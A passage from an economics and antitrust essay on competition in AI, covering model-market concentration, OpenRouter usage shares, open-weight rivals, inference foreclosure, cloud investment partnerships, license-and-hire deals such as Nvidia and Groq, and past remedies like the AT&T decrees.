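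Akimitsu concludes that antitrust law can't reach the most concentrated layers because they are foreign or state-controlled. That fits gallium, but not accelerators, since Nvidia is American. A more general obstacle is that a monopoly won by making the best product is lawful. Developers have also written a great deal of software with CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, and would have to adapt it to use another company's chips. This barrier is much like the one that protected Windows, whose rivals had too few applications.

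Nvidia's position in AI chips does not by itself keep new developers out of the market for models. A supplier that sells to everyone usually gains when its customers compete, because they buy more. It can still make entry more expensive by charging high prices, and if it also competes with its customers, it has more reason to favor some of them over others.

### Why the number of model developers might shrink

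In *Concentrating Intelligence*, Korinek and Vipra (2024) make the fullest economic case that the market for models will tend toward concentration. They first argue that the largest developers have economies of scale, because a developer pays a large fixed cost to train a model, a smaller fixed cost to adapt it to each use, and a fairly low variable cost for each answer. The largest developers also have economies of scope, because one model can edit text, check computer code and plan holidays, while the developer of a specialized model has to recover its training costs from a single use.

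Training also requires three scarce inputs, the first of which is computing power. Spending on computing power for leading models has roughly tripled every year over the past fifteen years, and the computing for Google's Gemini Ultra cost an estimated $130 million in 2023. At that rate, a leading model would cost about $3.8 billion in 2026 and $350 billion in 2030, which suggests the trend can't last much longer.

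Developers also need data, which website owners have become less willing to provide. In one study, 79 percent of American news sites blocked OpenAI's data-collecting software. Google and Meta can train on material from their own services. Artificial training data reduces this advantage, but producing it takes more computing power. The third input is skilled researchers. They prefer to work where they have plenty of computing power and good colleagues, so a newcomer has to pay them extra to move.

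Network effects are weaker in AI models than in social media, but Korinek and Vipra suggest that a leading developer could also pull ahead by using its best model to speed up its own research. It could then build the next model sooner than its rivals, and its lead may grow with each generation. That would make concentration much more likely than the cost structure alone does, unless the difficulty of each new advance rose as fast as the speed of research.

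### When a larger market has no more firms

A growing market usually has room for more firms, but it may not when firms can attract customers by spending more on quality. The economist John Sutton explained why in *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (1991). Firms spend more as the market grows, so the cost of competing rises too.

Suppose that several equal firms share a market whose total sales are *S* over the commercial life of a model. Each firm keeps a fraction *g* of its revenue after paying for inference and spends *F* on development. The number of firms that can break even is at most

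*gS*/*F*.

| Total sales | Margin after inference | Development cost per firm | Firms that can break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| $40 billion | 50% | $2 billion | 10 |
| $80 billion | 50% | $2 billion | 20 |
| $80 billion | 50% | $4 billion | 10 |
| $80 billion | 50% | $8 billion | 5 |
| $80 billion | 25% | $4 billion | 5 |

If a market has room for ten firms and sales double while development costs stay the same, it has room for twenty. If development costs also double, the number stays at ten, and if they quadruple, it falls to five. A price war that halves the margin also halves the number of firms that can survive.

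OpenAI's accounts imply that, at its gross margin of 39 percent, it would have needed about $22 billion in revenue in the first quarter of 2026 to cover research and development alone, almost four times its actual revenue. Anthropic's operating profit in the second quarter shows that a leading developer can cover its costs, but one company's profit does not show how many developers can do so at once.

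Korinek and Vipra say it is unclear whether investment requirements or expected profits will grow faster. Sutton's argument also depends on customers wanting the best model enough to pay for it. If many customers are satisfied with a cheaper one, a firm can survive without matching the leaders' spending.

### What the model figures measure

Akimitsu's index of about 1,150 for models is based on data for a single day, July 20, 2026, from OpenRouter, a service that lets programmers use hundreds of models through one interface and switch between them easily. OpenRouter counts tokens, the short pieces of text that models read and write.

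OpenRouter's customers are unusually willing to switch between AI models. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) notes that the platform mostly serves application developers who want that option. OpenRouter's data leave out large companies with negotiated contracts, as well as consumer products such as ChatGPT, so they probably overstate how readily customers switch in the wider market.

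Counting tokens also gives cheap models the same weight as expensive ones. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) reports that in 2025 closed models, which customers can use only on the developer's terms, cost an average of $1.86 per million tokens on OpenRouter, while open models, which anyone can download, cost $0.23. In July 2026 closed models from the four leading American developers handled 23 percent of the platform's tokens. If those models had cost the 2025 average for closed models and all others the average for open ones, the four developers would have received about 71 percent of spending on the platform.

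Other measures of the model market suggest that a few developers lead by more than the OpenRouter figure implies.

| Measure | Leading developers | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on generative AI | OpenAI 39%, Microsoft 30%, Google 7% | End of 2023 |
| Business use through programming interfaces | Anthropic 32%, OpenAI 25%, Google 20% | Reported in April 2026 |
| Quarterly revenue | Anthropic about $17 billion, OpenAI $10 billion | Third quarter of 2026 |
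| Consumer use | ChatGPT, 900 million weekly users | February 2026 |
| Consumer use | Gemini app, 750 million monthly users | End of 2025 |

The 2023 shares come from Korinek and Vipra. Microsoft's products ran on OpenAI's models that year, so OpenAI's technology accounted for 69 percent of spending. The business shares and user numbers come from *The Inference Bottleneck* (Besanson, 2026). The three leaders' business shares contribute 32² + 25² + 20² = 2,049 points to the HHI, so this part of the market is highly concentrated under the guidelines even without counting other firms.

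Market shares can't be calculated from the revenue figures, because Google and Microsoft sell much of their AI as part of larger products. They can't be calculated from the user numbers either, because weekly and monthly counts aren't comparable.

OpenAI's lead over its rivals has shrunk since 2023. Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, calculates that the HHI of the model market fell from 4,558 to 2,086 in three years. The market has clearly become less concentrated, but the claim that it is now unconcentrated depends mainly on customers being able to switch unusually easily.

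### New developers and falling prices

In 2023 OpenAI's GPT-4 was well ahead of every other model. By November 2024, according to Korinek and Vipra, sixteen developers had produced models better than the original GPT-4. Elon Musk founded one of them, xAI, in March 2023, and within 17 months it had a model among the top three. Entry was possible but required enormous sums of money, which is a high barrier by most standards, though not for the largest technology firms.

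*The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) uses data from OpenRouter and Microsoft's Azure cloud to study the market for AI models. Two of the four researchers work for Microsoft and one for Amazon. The number of developers with models on OpenRouter rose from 43 to 85 during 2025. Of those 85, 75 offered open models. The number offering closed models stayed at ten from April to December.

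That pattern fits Sutton's argument. Demirer and colleagues cite an estimate that business spending on access to models more than doubled in the first half of 2025. Yet no new closed developers appeared on the platform after April. Eight months is a short period, though, and a company could have been training its first model with nothing yet to sell.

Prices for a given level of ability have fallen sharply. The price of the cheapest model as capable as GPT-4 fell to about a thousandth of its earlier level in two years. But the average price that customers paid per token hardly changed during 2025, because they kept moving to better models. Du finds rapid price declines for cheap and mid-range models but no clear trend for the most advanced ones, partly because models that work through a problem at length before answering cost far more.

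Falling prices are good evidence of progress but weaker evidence of competition, because even a monopolist would cut prices if its costs fell. The pattern of price changes is better evidence. Developers of closed models usually kept a model's price fixed and improved the next version, while companies running open models changed prices much more often. Customers benefited in both cases, but only the frequent changes look like ordinary price competition.

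### Switching between models

Customers on OpenRouter switched quickly when better models appeared, and market shares there changed faster than in most older software markets. Anthropic had half of the platform's use at one point in early 2025, Google had just over 40 percent by the middle of the year, and xAI took large shares from both in late August. None of the ten most popular models in December had existed in February.

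Some of this turnover took place within a single company. When Anthropic released a new version of its Sonnet model, most of that version's users came from earlier ones. Turnover among models therefore exaggerates how often customers change suppliers, though upgrades within one company don't explain the shifts between Anthropic, Google and xAI.

Azure's records include more established companies. The share of customers using more than one model rose from about 25 to 50 percent between mid-2023 and mid-2025. But most of those customers sent more than 90 percent of their requests to one model, which looks more like testing an alternative than relying on several suppliers. Only OpenAI's models were widely used on Azure in that period, so many customers using two models may have had only one supplier.

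Demirer and colleagues estimated how customers respond to price, using daily differences between companies that run the same model. A 1 percent price increase reduced a company's sales of that model by only slightly more than 1 percent. If a company permanently lost 1.1 percent of its sales for each 1 percent increase, it would maximize its profit by charging 1.1/(1.1 − 1) = 11 times its marginal cost. That much market power is implausible for companies selling access to identical models, so the estimate probably reflects customers' slow reactions from one day to the next.

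*State of AI* (2026), another study of OpenRouter, finds little relationship between a model's price and its use and concludes that closed developers have pricing power for important tasks. That may be true, but the comparison can't establish it, because better models tend to cost more and attract more use, which can hide customers' sensitivity to price.

Longer-term data suggest that customers do switch to cheaper models. Between May and September 2025, closed models handled about 80 percent of OpenRouter's tokens, even though open models cost far less and performed about 90 percent as well. By July 2026, the share handled by the four leading American developers' closed models was down to 23 percent. Use of these models was still growing in absolute terms, so new customers and new uses may explain much of the change. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* infers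 that switching costs delay customers but don't keep them permanently when the difference in price and performance is large enough.

### Open-weight models as competitors

The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, the numbers that the model learned in training, so anyone with suitable hardware can run it. A company can therefore enter the inference business without paying to train a model. By late 2025, the number of companies running models on OpenRouter had risen from 27 to 90 in about a year. At least ten companies were then selling access to each of 14 open models, so none of them could raise its price much without losing customers to others offering the same model.

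Open models can also limit what closed developers charge. On OpenRouter, they cost about 87 percent less than closed models of similar measured ability. The Toulouse School of Economics paper *How should AI be priced?* predicts that when a cheap open model appears, the least demanding users will adopt it, the most demanding will stay with a premium model, and the closed developer will do best by cutting prices for those in between. OpenAI's price cuts on two models in July 2026 fit this prediction, although efficiency gains could also explain them.

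Competition among models is strongest where customers don't need the best one. Demirer and colleagues found that programmers mostly used models close to the best available, while people translating text were satisfied with much weaker ones. A bank sorting routine emails may have dozens of adequate suppliers, compared with three or four for a software company that wants the strongest coding model. A single HHI calculated across all models doesn't show this difference in the number of suitable suppliers.

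Open models' share of usage on OpenRouter rose from about 25 percent in January 2025 to 45 percent in August, then fell back to 25 percent by December as xAI's closed coding model became popular. According to Akimitsu, Chinese open-weight models alone had about 66 percent in July 2026. The market is considerably less competitive for customers that won't use Chinese models for legal or security reasons.

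Companies that publish their models for free need another way to pay for training. Meta released its Llama models while earning its money from advertising, and Alibaba charges for running its Qwen models on its cloud. Companies' reasons for publishing can change. Meta did not release the weights of its 2026 model, Muse Spark, according to a revised version of *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025). A company can't recall weights that people have already downloaded, but it can keep its next model closed, and an old model loses much of its value within a year. Open models provide strong competition now, but a fairly small number of companies decide whether that continues.

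### Foreclosure through access to inference

An AI developer that sells access to its models to application makers may also compete with them. Anthropic, for example, sells a coding tool, Claude Code, and also sells access to its models to the makers of other coding tools, such as Cursor. Vertical foreclosure occurs when a firm that controls an input denies it to downstream rivals or worsens their terms. An AI developer could do this without changing its prices, by answering rivals' requests more slowly, limiting how much text they can send or withholding features.

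Besanson uses a mathematical model to work out when this would be profitable. One developer sells inference to identical rival applications and also has its own. Poorer service drives some of the rivals' customers to the developer's application, but it also drives some rivals away, and they stop paying for inference. The developer gives rivals worse service than its own application if

*αmu*(1 − *u* + *s*) > *prη*/*q*.

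The left side is the gain, where *α* is how much an application's quality depends on inference, *m* is the developer's profit per application customer, *u* is the market share of the developer's application and *s* is each rival's share. The right side is the lost inference revenue, where *p* is the price of access, *r* is the probability that a rival enters, *η* is how strongly entry responds to the quality of service and *q* is the quality that rivals receive.

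Suppose *α* is 0.75, *m* is 0.5, *p* is 0.15, *r* and *η* are 0.5, *q* is 0.8 and each rival has 10 percent of the market. If the developer's own application has 30 percent, the gain is 0.09 and the loss is about 0.047, so the developer profits from giving rivals worse service. If its application has only 10 percent, the gain falls to about 0.038 and the developer does better by treating rivals equally. A company that earns most of its money from selling inference therefore has less reason to give its customers worse service than one that earns most of its money from its own applications.

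The main weakness of Besanson's model is that it assumes only one AI developer. An application maker that can easily switch developers will leave if it gets poor service, and many companies now use software that routes requests among several AI models. Besanson accepts that easy switching reduces the incentive to foreclose, but allows for it only by adjusting *η*.

The danger is greater when switching suppliers is expensive. Suppose an application maker earns $10 million a year with its present supplier and could earn the same with another after spending $3 million to rebuild its product. Counting only the first year, it has no reason to leave unless worse service cuts its profit below $7 million. A supplier can therefore gain by offering generous access early and restricting it once customers depend on it.

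Besanson also uses the model to rank actual companies by how much they could gain from foreclosure, and places Google and OpenAI highest. The numbers behind the ranking deserve little weight. The paper reports a gap of 0.27 between the quality of Google's own service and that of its rivals, on a scale from 0 to 1. With the paper's own values for Google, its formula gives at most about 0.05, whatever the market shares. Several of those values are also Besanson's judgments rather than measurements.

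Developers can also keep their best model from rivals altogether. In April 2026 Anthropic gave only about a dozen partners access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusual cybersecurity abilities. Restricting access can protect the public from a dangerous capability, but it can also give favored companies an advantage. A court would need to know how Anthropic chose the partners and whether any excluded customers competed with it.

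So far, foreclosure through inference is mainly a theoretical concern. Besanson found no public evidence as of April 2026 that Anthropic favored Claude Code over rival coding tools. In March, Microsoft had given customers more ability to choose Anthropic's Claude within its Copilot assistant, making Copilot less dependent on OpenAI. Besanson and Celani's *The Inference Bottleneck* (2026), a companion essay on policy, suggests comparing the speed and error rates that a developer's own products and outside customers get under the same conditions. Even a large difference could be innocent, since a developer may run its application on the same servers as its model. *Trinko* would also make it hard for a plaintiff to force a developer to deal with a rival.

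### Openness as a way to keep customers

Openness can help newcomers, but it can also help a leading developer keep its customers. Xu and colleagues study a theoretical market with an established developer, a company that builds an application on that developer's model, and a new developer that enters in a second period. When the established developer publishes tools, documentation or weights, its model becomes cheaper to adapt, so the application attracts more use. Some of that material also makes the newcomer's model cheaper to adapt, which makes it easier for the application company to switch to the newcomer.

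The application maker meanwhile gains experience that is useful only with the first model. In the second period, when both developers charge the same low fee, it stays if

*kQ* ≥ *h*,

where *Q* is how much people used the application in the first period, *k* is how much the application maker learns from that use, and *h* is how open the first model was. The established developer can keep its customer by being less open. It can also charge less at the start, which increases use and so the value of staying.

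The results below use the values from one of the paper's examples, in which the first-period fee is either 2.5 or 0.5 and openness can take any value from 0 to 1.5.

| Strength of learning, *k* | Most profitable fee | Most profitable openness | Second-period choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2.5 | 1.5 | The newcomer |
| 0.20 | 2.5 | 0.33 | The established developer |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 1.29 | The established developer |

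When learning is weak, keeping the customer costs too much, so the developer opens its model fully, charges a high fee and accepts losing the customer later. When learning is stronger, it restricts openness. When learning is stronger still, a low fee creates so much experience that the developer can open most of its model without losing the customer. An open model therefore does not always mean that its developer has given up on keeping customers.

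A law requiring full openness could reduce use of an application at first and increase it later. With *k* at 0.25, the developer would no longer be able to keep the customer, so it would raise its first-period fee from 0.5 to 2.5. Use of the application would fall from about 5.1 to 3.1 in the first period, but would reach 14.1 instead of 12.9 in the second. Whether users gain overall depends on the parameter values, and Xu and colleagues identify cases in which the early loss exceeds the later gain.

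The main version of the model assumes that the newcomer enters, so it explains how a leader keeps a customer more directly than how it deters entry. But a developer that expected to win no customers would have little reason to enter, and an extension of the model lets the newcomer decide whether to do so. The model also assumes that the two developers' AI models are equally capable and that experience gained in the first period is useless with the second AI model. If much of that experience carries over, the customer is harder to keep. The rapid switching on OpenRouter suggests that customers there learn little that is specific to one AI model, but a hospital or bank that has spent a year testing a single system may have learned much more.

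### AI assistants and the older markets

AI assistants could weaken Google's position in search by answering questions that people would once have typed into a search engine. Google still had about 90 percent of global search in early 2026, according to Besanson. That figure counts only searches on search engines, so it doesn't measure any shift to assistants. If people put 30 out of 100 questions to ChatGPT and Google handled 90 percent of the other 70, Google would still have 90 percent of search but only 63 percent of all the questions.

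ChatGPT had 900 million weekly users by February 2026, so Google has a large new rival for at least some questions. People also use assistants to write, program and talk, which takes little business from a search engine. Google's advertising revenue depends most on questions that lead to a purchase, and total user numbers don't measure how many of those have moved to ChatGPT.

Google has also used its older products to compete in AI. Its AI-written answers appear above search results and reach more than 2 billion people a month. Its Gemini app grew from 450 million to 750 million monthly users during 2025. Better models may explain some of that growth, but few newcomers could place a product in front of so many people.

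Microsoft's experience suggests that distributing an AI assistant through widely used software is less of an advantage than it looks. Customers who already used Microsoft's software every day often preferred another company's assistant. In early 2026, only 15 million of Microsoft's about 450 million paid business subscriptions to its office software included its Copilot assistant. Copilot's share of people who pay for AI fell from 18.8 percent in July 2025 to 11.5 percent in January 2026.

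OpenAI and Anthropic, both founded after 2014, became leaders in a market that Google and Microsoft had strong reasons to want for themselves. Their success is evidence that the older firms cannot keep newcomers out of every market they choose, although both start-ups relied on money and computing from large technology companies. It is weaker evidence that the older monopolies are ending. Windows still runs about 70 percent of desktop computers, and Microsoft's office subscriptions show no sign of collapse. A better test for search would be to repeat the 2020 study in which Google found it could worsen its results without losing revenue. If AI assistants have become a close substitute for search, worse results should now reduce its revenue.

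## AI partnerships and deals that license technology and hire staff

OpenAI and Anthropic have stayed independent, but both took billions of dollars from cloud companies that supply their computing power and sell competing AI models. Other AI start-ups have licensed their technology to large firms that also hired their leaders. Neither arrangement is formally an acquisition, so either can escape the merger review an acquisition would face, even though it may affect competition in the same way.

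### Investments that return as cloud spending

The FTC's *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025) is the most detailed account of the cloud partnerships. For the report, the agency ordered five companies to hand over contracts and internal documents. The amounts below come from public reports up to January 2025.

| Partnership | Investment | Developer's promised spending on the investor's cloud |
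|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and OpenAI | $13.75 billion | "Billions" |
| Amazon and Anthropic | $8 billion | At least $4 billion |
| Google and Anthropic | $2.55 billion | At least $3 billion |

FTC staff use the term "circular spending" for deals in which a cloud company invests in an AI developer and the developer spends some of the money on the investor's servers. Suppose a cloud company pays $1 billion for a stake in a developer, which spends $800 million of it on the company's servers. If supplying that computing costs $500 million, the stake has a net cost of $700 million, so the cloud company can outbid a pension fund that has no servers to sell. This advantage disappears if computing is so scarce that the company could have sold the same capacity to someone else for $800 million, because the stake then costs it the full $1 billion. Microsoft and Amazon said in 2024 that they had too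 little AI capacity to meet demand, so the discount may have been small then.

One company said publicly that different teams had negotiated its investment and its cloud contract. Internal documents suggest that several of the companies saw the two as linked, and one cloud company listed the cloud commitment first among its reasons for a partnership.

### What the investors received

The terms varied, and the FTC often did not disclose which company had agreed to which terms. All three partnerships gave the investor equity or a right to profits, and public reports also describe revenue sharing. Amazon's and Google's shares in Anthropic had no voting rights. Microsoft had a non-voting observer on OpenAI's board until July 2024, and one person sat on both companies' boards for more than three years.

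In at least one partnership, the developer could not release a new model through its own service before offering it on the investor's cloud. This kept it from using better or earlier models to draw customers away from the investor. Microsoft was also OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider. Leaving a cloud is slow even when a contract allows it. OpenAI agreed in July 2019 to move to Microsoft's Azure and still seemed to be moving 17 months later.

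The investors also learned a great deal about partners they compete with. One received weekly revenue figures and customer updates from its partner. An ordinary shareholder might also receive the revenue figures, but it would not have a competing model to improve with them. At least one investor planned to train its own models on its partner's output, and another company mentioned in its documents the risk of an investor "cloning" its partner's research.

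Khan said in the FTC's announcement that such partnerships can "create lock-in, deprive start-ups of key AI inputs" and expose sensitive information. The evidence that they deprive start-ups of inputs is thin. One cloud company wrote in 2023 that it could not serve a growing number of start-ups that needed computing for short periods, but chips were scarce everywhere that year. The FTC's staff did not compare how the investors treated their partners with how they treated other developers, and did not judge whether anyone had broken the law. Ferguson (2025), in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, supported the study only in part and wrote that AI could be "a driving force for innovation." He became the FTC's chair three days later.

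### Why Britain could not review Microsoft's stake

British merger law recognizes three levels of control over a company: material influence over its policy, de facto control of its policy, and full legal control. According to the law firm Macfarlanes, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) can act only when one company gains one of these levels of control over another or moves up to a higher one.

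The CMA's mergers staff did not think Microsoft's first investment in OpenAI, in 2019, was worth investigating, because OpenAI sold nothing in Britain. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, and reinstated him four days later. The CMA opened an investigation because Microsoft may have played an important part in his return. The CMA's *Microsoft Corporation's partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025) concluded that Microsoft had held material influence since 2019 but had never gained de facto control. The deadline for reviewing the 2019 step had passed long before, so the CMA had no jurisdiction. The CMA stressed that it had not found the partnership to be free of competition concerns.

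Investors can most easily gain influence over a company while it is young and unimportant, but the deadline for challenging the deal may have passed by the time the company becomes important. American law is more flexible about timing. In 1957 the Supreme Court ruled that the 23 percent stake du Pont had bought in General Motors some forty years earlier violated the Clayton Act, because it helped du Pont win the carmaker's orders for paint and fabric. The same theory fits a cloud partnership fairly well, since a cloud provider's stake in an AI company could help it win that company's orders for computing. The government would still have to show that rival clouds had lost a substantial share of the market.

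### How the terms loosened

The CMA relied partly on a change the companies made during its investigation. OpenAI and the Chinese business newspaper Yicai have described later changes.

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| January 2025 | For most new computing capacity, Microsoft gives up exclusivity and keeps a right of first refusal |
| October 2025 | OpenAI may develop some products with other companies and agrees to buy $250 billion of Azure services |
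| February 2026 | Amazon announces a $50 billion investment in OpenAI |
| April 2026 | OpenAI may sell all its products on any cloud |

OpenAI says that under the April agreement, Microsoft keeps its license to OpenAI's models until 2032, but other companies can now license them too. OpenAI will pay Microsoft a share of its revenue until 2030, up to a fixed total.

OpenAI's cloud spending has also outgrown Microsoft's investment that started it. *OpenAI撑起微软七成AI收入，合作背后竞争升温* (陆, 2026) reports from Microsoft's filings that the company had actually paid OpenAI $11.9 billion by June 2026 and received $24.1 billion from the relationship in the preceding twelve months alone. *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (Bishop, 2026) reports that OpenAI brought in another $10 billion for Microsoft in the following quarter, about as much as OpenAI's own revenue for the period. Most of this money must have come from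 OpenAI's customers and other investors, so Microsoft is no longer mainly paying itself.

Amazon's newer deal with Anthropic is similar. In April 2026 Amazon invested $5 billion and offered up to $20 billion more, and Anthropic promised to spend at least $100 billion on Amazon's cloud over ten years. That promise may not account for most of Anthropic's spending on computing. Lorica's figures imply that Anthropic earned about $2 for each dollar it spent on computing in the second quarter. At that ratio, third-quarter revenue of $17 billion means computing costs of roughly $33 billion a year. The promise to Amazon averages at least $10 billion a year, or about 30 percent of that.

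OpenAI escaped most of the exclusivity that worried the FTC without a court order. Its investors' money also helped create two strong competitors to Google and to Microsoft's own models. Both facts favor the partnerships, but OpenAI had unusual bargaining power because, by one estimate, it accounted for about 70 percent of Microsoft's AI revenue. A smaller developer could hardly have forced the same changes. Amazon's stakes in both OpenAI and Anthropic raise a newer concern, because a shareholder in two rivals gains less when one takes customers from the other. Whether that affects prices depends on how much influence Amazon has over either company.

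### Licensing the technology and hiring the staff

In a license-and-hire deal, a large firm pays to use a start-up's technology and hires its key people, while the start-up continues under its old name. The dates of the first three deals below come from the FTC, and the dollar amounts come from news reports.

| Date | Large firm and start-up | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | Microsoft and Inflection | Inflection's chief executive became head of Microsoft AI |
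| June 2024 | Amazon and Adept | Adept's chief executive took over one of Amazon's AI units |
| August 2024 | Google and Character.AI | $2.7 billion; a founder became one of three leaders of Google's Gemini models |
| July 2025 | Google and Windsurf | $2.4 billion; another start-up, Cognition, bought the rest of Windsurf within days |
| December 2025 | Nvidia and Groq | $17 billion or $20 billion; Groq's founder joined Nvidia |
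| August 2026 | Nvidia and Poolside | Nvidia planned to pay $6 billion for a license, invest $1 billion and take on more than 100 employees |

A firm can gain from such a deal even if the start-up was never going to compete with it. *Startup Acquisitions* (2023) models what it calls talent hoarding, in which a firm hires skilled people partly to keep them from a competitor. Suppose a team would add 10 to the market leader's profit or 12 to a rival's, and the leader would lose 5 if the rival hired the team. The leader would pay up to 15 for the team and the rival only up to 12, so the team joins the leader even though it would be more productive at the rival. The paper also cites work showing that hiring a start-up's staff can hold down their pay by removing the employer most likely to bid for the same workers.

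The innocent explanation is that the employees wanted to leave. California, where many of these companies are based, voids nearly all agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor, so a large firm could hire the founders and pay the start-up nothing. The license fee at least compensates the investors who financed the work, which makes them more willing to finance the next company. A start-up that has run short of money to train models may also do no better on its own.

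### Nvidia and Groq

Groq, founded in 2016, designed chips for inference. It competed with Nvidia, whose accelerators also run inference, though Nvidia sells most accelerators and Groq was very small. In December 2025 Nvidia took a non-exclusive license to Groq's chip technology and hired several of its executives, including the founder and chief executive, Jonathan Ross, and the chief operating officer, Sunny Madra.

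Reuters' *DOJ probes Nvidia's licensing deal with AI startup Groq, NYT reports* (2026) puts the price of Nvidia's deal with Groq at $17 billion, and ServerNews' *Минюст США проверит сделку NVIDIA с Groq, но это ничего не изменит* (2026) puts it at $20 billion. Even the lower figure is more than twice the $7 billion at which investors had valued Groq. A non-exclusive license would normally be worth less than the company itself. Nvidia might have paid so much because it could sell the technology to far more customers than Groq could, because it wanted Groq's team, or because it wanted to eliminate a competitor, but the price alone doesn't show which of these motives applied.

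Groq survived, at least as a cloud business. According to 许, in *规避反垄断审查？*, it still rents out computing on its own chips and has raised $350 million in a funding round that included Nvidia. Nvidia announced in August 2026 that a product called Groq 3 LPX was in full production. Nvidia therefore did not shelve the technology, whereas a firm making a killer acquisition would have.

In September 2026 the New York Times reported that the Justice Department was investigating whether Nvidia had structured its deal with Groq to avoid antitrust review. The investigation began soon after the deal was announced, and the department sent Nvidia a formal request for information. According to the Times, the department could still find that Nvidia did nothing wrong and was unlikely to try to undo the deal. Nvidia called the Groq story "a prime example of the American system working as designed." According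 to 许, Ferguson said in January that the FTC was looking at deals of this type, and senators Elizabeth Warren and Richard Blumenthal had asked both agencies to investigate them as "de facto" mergers.

### When a license counts as a merger

Section 7 of the Clayton Act covers purchases of shares and of "any part of the assets" of another company. Courts have sometimes read "assets" broadly. In a 1960 case about Columbia Pictures, a federal judge applied the section to an exclusive license to distribute another studio's films on television. But Groq's license is not exclusive, so Groq still has everything it licensed, and its engineers were not assets it owned.

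Stanciuc (2026), in *The Justice Department is investigating whether Nvidia structured its Groq deal*, expects a case to be difficult because antitrust enforcement generally depends on whether control of a company has changed hands. The du Pont ruling shows that control is not always necessary, but du Pont had at least bought shares. The government would have to argue that Nvidia's license and the team it hired together amounted to Groq's chip-design business, even if neither alone would count as an asset purchase. It could also sue under monopolization law, as the FTC did over Instagram, but it would first have to prove that Nvidia has monopoly power.

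The separate duty to notify the agencies depends mostly on a deal's form. An exclusive license can count as a purchase of assets, but a non-exclusive one usually doesn't, and neither does hiring. However, under a federal rule, the agencies must ignore any device that companies use "for the purpose of avoiding" notification and judge the substance of the deal. Nvidia's reasons for choosing a license are therefore important. Emails could decide the case if they showed that executives discussed buying Groq and settled on a license because a merger review would take a year.

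The fine for failing to notify would hardly deter anyone. In 2025 the maximum was $53,088 a day. Over the roughly 260 days between the deal and the September reports, that would total about $14 million, or less than 0.1 percent of $17 billion. A company has more to lose by notifying, because the government may then sue to stop the deal before it closes.

Britain's Competition and Markets Authority treated Microsoft's hiring of Inflection's staff and the accompanying license as a merger, then cleared it because Inflection had not been a strong competitor. The case shows that a merger authority can review a license-and-hire deal even if it is not structured as an acquisition, and that reviewing such deals would not mean banning them.

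### Evidence that would settle it

Groq's survival is weak evidence that it remains an independent chip designer, since a company can keep its servers running after losing the people who could design its next chip. Better evidence would be how many of its chip designers moved to Nvidia and whether those who stayed are still developing new chips. If they have stopped, the market has lost an independent chip designer, regardless of the license terms.

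If another chipmaker bought the same license, that would be good evidence for Nvidia because it would show that the technology can spread without the original team. The license's non-exclusive terms would matter much less if AMD, for instance, had asked for a license and concluded that it was worthless without Ross's engineers.

Nvidia's sales records could show whether customers used Groq's offers to negotiate lower prices, and whether those discounts ended after December 2025. Evidence about the engineers' other options also matters. If Groq was about to run out of money and its engineers had offers from several companies, the deal may have harmed customers little. If the engineers would otherwise have stayed to build another generation of chips, Nvidia's customers probably lost a future alternative, even though they got Groq's existing technology sooner.

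To assess the cloud partnerships, investigators would need to compare the prices, waiting times and chips that each cloud company offered its partner with those it offered similar developers in which it held no stake. The FTC's study did not include this comparison. Worse terms for the other developers would suggest foreclosure if the cloud company had spare capacity and those developers' orders were as large and as certain as the partner's.

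## Break-ups, conduct orders and platform rules, and what they achieved

Stricter enforcement helps customers only if courts and regulators can restore competition after a firm has suppressed it. They have three main ways to try. A judge can order a structural remedy, which makes a company sell or separate part of its business, or a conduct remedy, which requires or forbids certain behavior without breaking it up. The third way is to write rules in advance for the largest platforms, as the European Union and Britain have done, so that regulators don't have to prove an antitrust violation before they act.

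### What each approach has to achieve

In its 2001 Microsoft ruling, the D.C. Circuit told judges to end the illegal conduct, deny the company what it gained, and prevent practices likely to create a monopoly again. Ending the conduct is usually the easiest of these. For years after the conduct stops, a software company may keep the users and data it gained.

A conduct order also leaves the company with the same reasons to misbehave. Suppose a company can earn an extra $300 million by favoring its own exchange in an auction, and supervisors have a 10 percent chance of catching it. Only a penalty above $3 billion would make this unprofitable. If the company had to sell the exchange, it would no longer gain from favoring it. But if running the two businesses together saves $400 million a year, a sale would also end that saving.

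| Approach | What it must achieve | Supervision | Common way to fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break-up | Create separate firms that can survive and want to compete | Heavy during the separation, lighter afterward | The parts work worse alone, or merge again |
| Conduct order | Remove the advantage that the illegal conduct created | A court or committee for the whole term | The company finds another method, or the market changes before the order takes effect |
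| Rules in advance | Keep a market open without a lawsuit over each practice | A permanent regulator | The company complies in ways that change little, or withholds useful features |

### The two Bell decrees

AT&T, which ran most US telephone service as the Bell System, faced both a conduct order and a break-up. In 1949 the Justice Department sued to make it give up Western Electric, the subsidiary that made its equipment. Under the 1956 settlement, AT&T kept Western Electric but had to license about 7,800 existing patents, nearly all without royalties, and stay out of most unregulated businesses.

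Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2020) studied the result in *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation*. They compared Bell's patents with others of the same age and technology that inventors had cited equally often before the lawsuit. Over the next five years, other companies' patents cited Bell's about 17 percent more than expected from this comparison. Young and small companies accounted for most of the increase. The researchers found no effect in telecommunications equipment, where Bell's telephone companies still bought almost everything from Western Electric, so outside companies had few potential buyers even for better equipment.

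The settlement also kept Bell out of computers and other new businesses. Some inventors may have entered those fields because they no longer feared Bell as a competitor, which would make the licenses look more effective than they were. This doesn't explain the lack of an effect in telecommunications, where inventors had the patents but no customers.

The Justice Department sued again in 1974, alleging that AT&T used its local networks to hold back long-distance rivals such as MCI and independent equipment makers. AT&T agreed in January 1982 to give up its local telephone companies, which became seven regional firms in 1984. These firms had no long-distance business, so they had no reason to give MCI a worse connection than they gave AT&T. AT&T's share of long-distance calling fell from more than 80 percent in 1984 to less than 60 percent by the mid-1990s.

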